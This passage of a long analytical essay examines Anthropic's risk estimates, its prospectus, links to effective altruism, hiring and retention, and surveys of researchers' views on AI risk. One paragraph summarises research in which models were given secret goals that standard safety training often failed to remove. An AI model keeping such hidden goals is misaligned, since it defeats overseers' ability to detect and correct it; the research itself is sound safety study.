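| October 2023, podcast interview | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| September 2025, Axios conference | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

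The estimate has hardly moved in three years, even though AI models improved enormously and researchers learned a lot about how they fail. The good and bad news may have canceled out, or the figure may reflect a general sense of serious danger and may never have been very sensitive to evidence.

Amodei's figure does not justify founding Anthropic either. Suppose a careful competitor would reduce the chance of extinction from 25% to 24%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. If the competitor instead made everyone hurry and raised the chance to 26%, 80 million more people would die on average. The higher the stakes, the more it matters which of these is true, and we can't learn that from the figure. Amodei's case for the company rests on the belief that other people would build AGI regardless.

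### *Core Views* and the case for building

Anthropic set out that case in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The argument started from the company's expectation that more computation would keep producing more capable systems, perhaps ones that could do most intellectual work within a decade or so. Anthropic admitted that this might sound grandiose, and that people who claim to be working on one of the biggest developments in history have nearly always been wrong.

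The essay gave no probability of disaster. It described three scenarios instead:

- In the optimistic one, existing methods for making AI systems behave well, or modest extensions of them, are already enough.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to collect the proof and raise the alarm so that others can stop its development.

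Anthropic said it did not know which scenario was real and would try to find out. It argued that researchers needed to work on the most capable models to do that, because some dangers may appear only in those models.

One example of what the company had in mind is an experiment that Vox watched Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger plan in 2023. He would give a version of Claude a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then test whether standard safety training removed the secret goal. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since deception might disappear in training because it was inefficient. Hubinger's team published its results in January 2024, using models with different hidden behaviours. Safety training often failed to remove these behaviours, which were most persistent in the largest models.

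The result from Hubinger's team is decent evidence that studying some safety questions requires large models. It is weaker evidence that the world needed another company at the frontier, since a lab could run such tests on models a little behind the best. The team also planted the behaviour it studied, so the result doesn't show whether models would develop hidden behaviour by themselves.

Amodei took the same line with TIME in 2024. "We're not a company that believes a certain set of things" about AI's dangers, he said, because the nature of those dangers was an empirical question. This is hard to reconcile with the memo, since a 20 to 30% chance of ruin is a belief about the dangers, and he held it before Anthropic had done most of its experiments. Amodei described the same period differently in a June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one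 day make biological weapons capable of threatening millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that could in extreme cases threaten humanity. It was unclear, he wrote, what form the risks would take and how to test for them.

The later version seems more accurate. Anthropic was open-minded about how AI might go wrong and much less so about whether it might.

### From the essays to the prospectus

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) compared humanity's encounter with powerful AI to a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asked readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom was certain and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He criticized the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

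Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that some of Amodei's descriptions of the views of people more worried than him were a clear strawman. He read the central message of Amodei's essay as saying that AI might kill everyone but that nobody should say so too plainly or propose anything too costly. He also objected that Amodei had more or less affirmed his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

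According to 新智元, when a director suggested a charm offensive about cancer drugs and rare diseases, Amodei immediately rejected it on the grounds that the dangers of AI were existential. Anthropic then ran advertisements during the 2026 World Cup that included a row of gravestones, which a company that only wanted to look respectable would not have done.

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus American companies must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (L.A. Times, 2026) counts 42 uses in its 318 pages of the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. The founders' letter named four kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control, abuse by authoritarian governments, and economic disruption. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei was already concerned about economic disruption while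 at OpenAI, where he suggested to colleagues that immersive video games might calm the unrest caused by mass unemployment.

Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. The L.A. Times columnist found its warnings of human extinction remarkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and impersonally, to sound as normal as possible. They were probably using different standards, since the prospectus is alarming compared with those of other companies but mild compared with the 2022 memo. In the prospectus, advanced AI poses existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which makes the danger sound like a problem with careless developers. Amodei made no exception for careful ones in the memo. His estimate may be missing from the prospectus because lawyers write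 these documents and avoid numbers they might have to defend in court, but investors might still have wanted to know it.

Anthropic's commitments have changed more than its tone. In 2023 Vox reported that the founders were ceding control of the board to a group of outside experts, now called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders will run the company indefinitely and can overrule the Trust with the help of employees. In 2024 TIME described Anthropic's pledge not to release AI above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

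Mowshowitz also concluded that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Legg had feared the same process, which he called an intelligence explosion. Anthropic had said in *Core Views* that it generally did not publish its work on improving capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field, but its 2026 plan, as Mowshowitz read it, was to speed up.

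At Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, but treating the rest of its proposal to slow down as something the whole industry must do together. Investors would be wise to rely on the prospectus, because a company can be sued over what it says there.

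The belief that has changed least is that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. The 2026 essay calls this "inevitable", and the Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, lists it among the things Anthropic's staff treat as obvious. It is also the hardest belief to test, since nobody can rerun the past decade without the labs. A former employee complained to the Post that the company's reasoning had no stopping point: "because we’re doing it responsibly, it’s responsible to acquire more power". One could defend every concession to commercial pressure since 2022 this way, and some of them may have been right.

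### Whether they are effective altruists

After Bankman-Fried's downfall, Dario Amodei said that he did not consider himself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated.

That March, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accused Anthropic of not being candid about its connections to the movement. Dario was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025. Several of the early investors belonged to the movement or funded it. The siblings have also pledged 80% of their founding shares to charity, worth more than $17 billion each on the day after the listing, and Freedom Bunker traces that pledge to effective altruism.

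The denials are easier to defend for Dario's beliefs about AI than for his giving. He found GiveWell after his father's death, and in December 2009 its blog published his guest post about how he had chosen where to donate that year, which shows early and enthusiastic involvement. But GiveWell then focused on saving lives in poor countries, and the effective altruism movement did not yet have its name. Dario had already made his forecast about the Singularity by then, so effective altruism cannot have first persuaded him that AI would be decisive.

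Amodei may have influenced effective altruism's view of AI risk, rather than the reverse. Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and in 2016 wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. By then he and Amodei were friends. Karnofsky attributed the change to many conversations, so it shouldn't be credited to Amodei alone, but the biggest funder in effective altruism had come to share a view that Amodei had held since before the movement existed.

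People can also leave a movement, or share its conclusions without joining. The Amodeis do not accept the label "effective altruist", but Dario easily qualifies if the term means someone who gives away most of their wealth by calculation and ranks AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. That definition is more useful than the label for working out where Anthropic's shared beliefs came from.

Some of Anthropic's old allies now want to disown the company in turn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

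There was no such rift in 2021. Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many were also effective altruists, according to Nolan. Many had already met the founders, read their work or lived with them before applying.

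## Hiring and retention records: job boards, training programmes, interviews and who stays

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. It had 5,300 when it went public in November 2026 (Fore 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). The founders cannot have known most of these people beforehand. Some came through the communities the founders belonged to, which by then had career advisers, a job board, training fellowships and conferences. Others presumably saw an advertisement for a very well-paid job.

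### How a student ends up at a lab

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described a hypothetical computer science student who is interested in the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on the risks. The student then takes a job building large language models at a tech company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Ahmed and her colleagues wrote that real people follow a very similar path.

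This student changed their mind some years before joining the company, among friends and reading lists that all supported the same view. A survey of the company's new staff would count the student as a believer from the first day, which would look like pure self-selection. Self-selection into a lab can therefore include a good deal of socialisation before the lab was involved.

Ahmed and her colleagues borrowed the idea of an epistemic culture from the sociology of science. It means the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows and which questions are worth asking. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, they examined the AI safety community in four places:

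- career advice and web forums, where newcomers meet the arguments and then hear about the jobs
- AI forecasting, in which members estimate such things as when AGI will arrive
- safety research, much of which members share and discuss on the forums
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on problems the organisers have chosen

They argued that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is near makes safety research look urgent, and a prize brings new people to the research, some of whom then ask a career adviser where to work. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund put a lot of money into such organisations in 2022, and the community carried on after FTX went bankrupt that year.

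The study is a useful description, but Ahmed and her colleagues did not count how many people took this path, so it could be 5% or 50% of a lab's staff. They also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on harms AI is already doing, so they had no comparison. Cancer researchers have conferences, prizes and career advice too. The AI safety community would be unusual if it rewarded people for agreeing with its main claims more than other fields do, and showing that would require knowing what happens to its sceptics.

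### The argument over 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, gives free career advice and runs a job board that connects people who worry about AI with the companies building it. In early 2024 the board listed vacancies at frontier labs among jobs it described as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world’s most pressing problems".

Remmelt Ellen, who wants governments and courts to restrict AI companies, had been complaining to 80,000 Hours about this since May 2023. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argued that even safety researchers do harm by working at a lab, because their methods make the lab's products easier to sell and managers under competitive pressure can move them to work they never agreed to do. He also thought that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic people to make its models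 more capable. Musk had a similar view of recruitment when he drafted OpenAI's launch announcement, but he saw the effect as a good thing.

80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Ellen had flagged, for a software engineer on a team working with human data, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting. It kept listing others, such as prompt engineer and IT support. It told Ellen that a job at a lab could be the best career step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles". In its own article on the subject, it urged readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. Ellen pointed out that the listings linked straight to the application page, so people could apply without seeing that article.

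One commenter went further than 80,000 Hours and argued that safety-minded people should take ordinary engineering jobs at the labs, because otherwise others would do the work about as well but without the concern about safety. The commenter also thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive people worried about safety could make the whole company more worried.

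This amounts to a plan for changing a company's beliefs through hiring. It relies on self-selection to bring in worried people and on socialisation to spread their views. But the new staff could instead come to share the company's beliefs. Ellen thought that working long hours in a for-profit company, among people on the same kind of pay, was bad for a researcher's judgement about safety. Neither of them offered evidence on which way the influence usually runs.

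Ellen also estimated, without giving a source, that more than half of the people who look at the job board know little about the possible problems with working at an AGI lab. If he was right, the board was less selective than it seems, because many of the people it sent to Anthropic or OpenAI had not thought much about catastrophe or about whether a careful lab should exist.

### Fellowships

Training fellowships involve far more contact with candidates than job boards do. A MATS fellow spends months on a project with a mentor, who may work at a frontier lab. A mentor who later recommends a fellow for a job knows much more about them than an interviewer could learn in an afternoon. MATS alumni have gone on to work at all three labs.

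Counting alumni at each lab would show how many people take this route, but not how the fellowship affected their beliefs. Mentors choose the fellows and may select applicants who already agree with them. Fellows then do hands-on research with AI models and spend their days with others who chose the same programme. An alumnus who arrives at a lab believing that AGI is near could have held that belief before applying, or formed it through the research or from other fellows.

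MATS is well placed to test whether its fellowship changes people's views. It rejects many more applicants than it accepts, so it could ask all of them for their AGI timeline and their estimate of existential risk, then ask again a year later. The most informative comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should have started with similar views. If those who got in became more worried or expected AGI sooner than those who narrowly missed, the fellowship probably caused the change. If both groups were equally convinced from the start and stayed that way, the programme would mainly be bringing together people who already shared these beliefs.

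### Thirty people at a conference

Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as registered from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined.

The 30 registrations at Anthropic were only a little over 1% of its workforce, which was about 2,500 by June. The other four companies had 14 registrations between them, which is under 0.25% of DeepMind's staff of about 6,000 alone. An Anthropic employee was therefore about five times as likely to register, and the real gap must be larger because this comparison leaves out staff at the other three companies.

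Geography may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco and DeepMind in London. It does not help explain the gap with OpenAI, which is also in San Francisco.

Conference registrations also leave out people who agree with the movement but don't want to attend. Transformer wrote that dozens of Anthropic employees, if not hundreds, have "almost certainly" signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Even 300 signatories would have been only 12% of the staff in June, and signing a pledge to give to charity doesn't show when a person expects AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote that many employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community", which could be true of someone who has never been to an effective altruism event.

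The three recruiters in the count may have gone for their own reasons, and Anthropic's recruiters surely visit other kinds of conference too. But if they were there to work, Anthropic was looking for staff in a place where nearly everyone had already heard the arguments about AI risk. Choosing such a venue would screen candidates without anyone having to ask about their beliefs.

### Anthropic's culture interview

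Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

Some candidates remember the money question as being about a stock crash, while others say it was about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee told Axios that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which could explain the difference.

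Two former employees said the share-price question was not previously part of the process, but candidates' posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that Anthropic was using it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts are consistent if the question was added to the interview fairly recently. In 2021 Anthropic had no product and its shares were unlikely to become valuable, so there would have been less reason to ask. Axios reports that Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which would be a good motive for adding the question.

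Researchers told The Information that at most firms the behavioural interview is a quick check that a candidate can get along with others. People who had been through Anthropic's said it carried more weight and dealt much more with ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed. The same engineer said Anthropic's recruiters also ask many candidates' former colleagues and friends about the candidates' character.

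There seems to be no public account of an equivalent interview at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but that is only weak evidence that they don't have one. Reporters paid particular attention to Anthropic's hiring in the months before its listing, and a lab that screens through referrals would have no such interview to report.

### Fear of AI or indifference to money

The share-price question could pick out people who fear AI, people who don't care much about money, or both. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility should find it easy to imagine a good reason for the company to stop, while someone who thinks the danger is nonsense would feel they were losing their savings for nothing. But a sceptic with simple tastes might accept the loss more readily than a frightened researcher with a mortgage.

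How much the question changes the make-up of the staff depends on how differently worried and unworried candidates answer it. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled candidates reach the interview, and half of them are worried about AI catastrophe. If 60% of the worried candidates pass and 40% of the others do, Anthropic ends up with 300 worried recruits and 200 unworried ones, so the worried share rises from 50% to 60%. If the question detects only an attachment to money, and both groups are equally attached to it, the share stays at 50%. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking candidates about AI risk on a separate form that interviewers never see.

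Candidates can also give the expected answer to the question without meaning it. Some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get a job at Anthropic (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*), and any coach who reads the news now knows what the interviewer wants to hear. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. That candidate may have been more honest than some of those who passed.

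What people give up to take a job is better evidence of what they value than what they say they would give up, but it is hard to see what Anthropic's recruits are giving up. The company doesn't negotiate over pay, which might put off a few people who care a great deal about it. However, in August 2026 it was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. At the price of the share sale, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. The average is so high partly because early employees own far more than recent ones, and an estimated 598 people other than the founders held over $100 million each. Even so, recruits who joined in 2026 were well paid. The researchers who turned down large offers elsewhere to join OpenAI in 2015 gave much stronger evidence of what they valued.

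One report suggests that Anthropic has screened for an opinion about AI itself. According to Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*, an anonymous candidate claimed to have been rejected after speaking up for open-source AI. The feedback reportedly suggested that the candidate "reflect" and perhaps get back in touch later. Opposition to open-source release is close to the careful-lab belief, because a company that has published a model can no longer control what people do with it. If Anthropic rejects candidates for this kind of view, it is selecting directly for one of its central beliefs. But nobody has verified the story, and the candidate, like many rejected applicants looking for an explanation, may have misjudged the reason.

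The interview probably selects more for willingness to go along with a costly safety decision than for any particular estimate of the danger. Nothing candidates have described would identify someone who privately thinks AGI is 50 years away. The timing is also somewhat ironic, because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards six months before Axios reported that it was asking recruits to imagine the company giving up entirely.

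### From 50 employees to 5,300

Nolan reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company had more than 800 employees in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and 2,500 in June 2026, according to Fortune. The community is unlikely to have supplied that many engineers, salespeople and accountants so quickly, so most of the present staff probably came from elsewhere.

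| When | Employees | Largest share of the November 2026 staff they could be |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 50 | 1% |
| Spring 2025 | more than 800 | 15% |
| June 2026 | 2,500 | 47% |
| November 2026 | 5,300 | 100% |

The June figure was probably out of date. Fore still gave "more than 2,500" in late August, when Anthropic had just over 500 vacancies, and a company with that many is unlikely to add 2,800 people in three months. Either way, about 85% of the people who worked at Anthropic when it went public had joined in the previous year and a half.

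A rough ceiling on how many of the 5,300 staff came from the AI safety and effective altruist communities is 1,340, or about a quarter. This assumes that all 800 employees in spring 2025 came from these communities and that none of them has left. It also assumes that 12% of the 4,500 later recruits were researchers, and that all 540 of them came from these communities. The 12% is based on vacancies in August 2026, when over 60 were in AI research and engineering, compared with about 90 in sales and 47 in security.

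The true share is likely to be far lower. If 60% of the early group came from these communities and a fifth of them have since left, 384 remain. If a fifth of the later researchers also came from these communities, that adds 108, for a total of 9% of the staff. These proportions are guesses, and the ceiling isn't strict, since effective altruists also work in policy, security and operations. But the communities could supply a majority of Anthropic's present employees only if they also filled most of the jobs in sales, finance and product engineering, and nothing suggests that they do.

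Anthropic's senior ranks have also changed. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) listed several leaders from ordinary technology companies. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became chief product officer in 2024. In October 2025 Rahul Patil came from Stripe to replace Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as chief technology officer. The head of information security came from Netflix. Research leadership changed much less. Jared Kaplan still led the science, McCandlish stayed on as chief architect, and Jan Leike, who had led a team at OpenAI working on controlling superhuman AI, ran alignment research.

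The founding beliefs are now much more common among leaders than in the company as a whole, as Van den Steen's theory would predict. A sceptical salesperson has very little influence on whether such a company trains a larger model.

Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the culture, which suggests he thinks it needs constant work. He could presumably spend less time on it if hiring reliably found people who already agreed with him.

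Even if a smaller share of staff come from the safety community, the share who hold its beliefs may not have fallen. In 2021, someone who expected AGI within a decade had most likely spent time on LessWrong or somewhere similar. By 2026, a person could reach the same view by using Claude to write software every day, without having heard of effective altruism. Newer recruits could therefore be as convinced as the early ones about timelines and scaling, and for better reasons. Fear of catastrophe and the careful-lab belief depend more on argument than on experience with a chatbot, so those beliefs are the most likely to have become less common as staff numbers grew.

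### Who stays

Retention figures could show whether people who doubt a lab's beliefs tend to leave it. The most detailed public ones come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses technology hiring. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites SignalFire's 2025 report, in which 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire also compared the number of engineers each company hired with the number it lost, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. The annual losses below are calculated from the two-year figures, assuming people leave at a steady rate.

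| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.68 |
| DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 2.07 |

It is unclear who these percentages cover. Nolan says they cover employees hired over the past two years, which would include people hired a month earlier. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, which makes more sense as a measure of retention.

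If TechRepublic is right, the 80% figure describes a small and unusual group. Anthropic had about 50 employees halfway through 2022, so it may have hired only 100 or so people in the period. Two more departures from a group that size would erase its lead over DeepMind. These recruits also joined when most of the staff came from the AI safety community, and the figure doesn't measure retention among the thousands who have arrived since.

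Shared beliefs are one of several possible explanations for the large gap in retention between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's recruits from those years lived through the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and former executives were starting companies and taking colleagues with them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired 20 people from the company before she announced her own venture in February 2025. To prevent such losses, OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and $20 million or more in extra equity to people considering joining Ilya Sutskever's new company. Money was not enough to keep everyone, though OpenAI would naturally have made its largest offers to the people most tempted to leave.

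DeepMind had nearly the same retention as Anthropic, though it was much less known for worrying about catastrophe. It has reportedly made some researchers sign agreements not to join a rival for six to twelve months after leaving, while paying their normal salary. Some people may have stayed to avoid spending up to a year out of a fast-moving field. The comparison suggests that a lab can keep its staff without strong shared beliefs, as long as it has another way to discourage them from leaving.

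In spring 2025, Anthropic offered to let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person. Anyone who expected such an offer had a good financial reason to stay for two years, whatever they thought about AGI.

SignalFire's hiring ratios are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's growth. A company that loses 11% of its engineers a year and hires 2.68 for each one lost grows its engineering staff by about 18% a year, but Anthropic's total staff tripled between spring 2025 and June 2026, after already growing very quickly. Either SignalFire's two measures cover different people or periods, or one of them is quite inaccurate. The ranking of the companies may still be right, but the figures are too unreliable for precise calculations.

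None of these figures includes what the leavers believed, so they can't show whether believers and doubters leave at different rates. If Anthropic lost 11% of each group every year, departures would not change the proportion of believers on its staff.

### Moves between labs

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Much of this imbalance could come from the sizes of the companies, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that people are choosing the lab whose values they like.

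DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025 and Anthropic had a little over 800. At the loss rates above, about 700 people a year would leave DeepMind and about 85 would leave Anthropic. If the same fraction of each group, say one in ten, joined the other lab, 70 people would go to Anthropic and eight or nine to DeepMind, a ratio of about 8 to 1 with no preference for either lab. If SignalFire counted people without adjusting for company size, its ratio of 11 to 1 would suggest only a mild preference for Anthropic. If it did adjust, the preference is very large. SignalFire's researchers thought some movement from a large, established team to a fashionable start-up was to be expected, but still found its scale "striking".

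Engineers may also prefer Anthropic for reasons unrelated to its views on AI. Anthropic is trying to hire developers, and developers like using Claude to write code. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, said that candidates named Anthropic as their dream company more often than any other, which she credited to its mission and culture. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the pattern was partly cyclical, since people want to work for whoever currently has the best model.

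Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025 was a more direct test. Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous sums, and Amodei refused to match them because it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. By his account, some of Anthropic's staff "wouldn’t even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He concluded that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" and that money could not buy it. At the time, only two engineers had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta, and both had previously worked at Meta for years.

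Staying turned out to be extremely profitable, however. Mint valued Anthropic at $170 billion that summer, and in late November 2026 its market value was about $1.35 trillion, roughly eight times as much. New share issues will have diluted each employee's stake somewhat, but an engineer who turned down Meta out of loyalty to the mission probably did as well as one who did so out of greed. The two motives are hard to separate even in principle, because a person who believes that AGI is near will also expect shares in a leading AI company to rise. Transformer reported in early 2026 that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell shares, and took this as a sign that many of them thought the company was undervalued. Their reluctance to sell is good evidence that they believed in the company or its technology, but not that they were worried about the technology's dangers.

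In a blog post on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". Recruits know what their new chief executive would like to hear, which is a reason to discount this a little. But at a conference in 2024 he said he also asks recruits to write a list of their reasons for choosing Anthropic and give it to the companies they turned down. He said that after five of these lists a rival gets "really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. If so, the labs will become more alike, and recruits will have less reason to choose between them on principle.

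People wrote those documents before they had worked at Anthropic, for a company that was not about to employ them, and had little to gain by exaggerating their concern. If rival labs kept them, they are among the best records, with dates, of what recruits believed before the work, their colleagues or their shares could change their minds.

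## Surveys: does earlier contact with the arguments predict concern?

Outsiders who want to know how people come to worry about AI have to rely mostly on surveys, because rival labs have little reason to publish the lists that Amodei's recruits sent them. The main surveys cover AI researchers in general, few of whom work at a frontier lab. They are still relevant to self-selection because they can show whether people who know the arguments about AI risk worry more than people who don't, and whether hearing the arguments changes anyone's mind.

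### A survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field, who was on a fellowship in Cambridge for research on AI risk, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

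About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
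| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages evidently come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, because every average is a multiple of 1/7 for the first group and of 1/14 for the second. One safety researcher switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move that group's average by 0.57.

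Even so, the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is too large for one person's answers to explain. The safety researchers tended to believe that current methods can produce AGI and that AGI could be catastrophic. The 14 people in industry were about as doubtful as the academics, so working with machine learning had apparently not led them to the labs' views. However, an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank sees very little of what staff at a frontier lab see.

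The respondents were also less divided than the averages suggest. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety, and 47% knew the alignment problem at least fairly well. Only 23% knew scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Slightly fewer (21%) knew instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Just 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim for what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

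People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the danger. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The gap looks larger in percentages. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

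Part of that gap comes from how Field found the respondents. Depending on how many people answered both questions, roughly 20 to 26 knew scalable oversight well enough to count, and three or four of them agreed about the off switch. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed. Their answers averaged 1.29 and so added up to nine, and a single 4 would have made the total at least ten. If all seven knew the term, which is likely given their job, leaving them out raises the 15% to between 21% and 23%. The remaining gap of nearly 20 points is based on fewer than 20 people who knew the term.

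### Three readings of the same correlation

The obvious interpretation is that the arguments persuade people. Field leans towards it, suggesting that much scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. If so, a lab could make sceptical engineers worried by giving them the research to read.

But people who were already worried also have more reason to read about the danger. People who can explain what it means for a planet to be in retrograde probably believe in astrology more often than people who can't, but hardly anyone would conclude that clearer explanations would persuade the sceptics. AI risk may well be different, but the correlation would look the same either way.

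A third trait could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Field quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which reasons from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which is willing to use thought experiments about very advanced systems. A person who enjoys such thought experiments would be more likely both to read about instrumental convergence and to take seriously a machine that does not exist yet. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on an agent that nobody can build, is a plausible example. In Field's sample, the more worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, which weakly supports this explanation.

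Field ran a small experiment that bears on persuasion. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random:

- the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, as a baseline

They then rated the same statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and Field concluded that the respondents had stable worldviews. One respondent objected to extrapolating trends, saying that if it worked, he "would be a very rich man investing in the stock market".

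This is only weak evidence against persuasion. 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and most people who change their minds about something as strange as human extinction presumably need longer.

### An evening at Harvard

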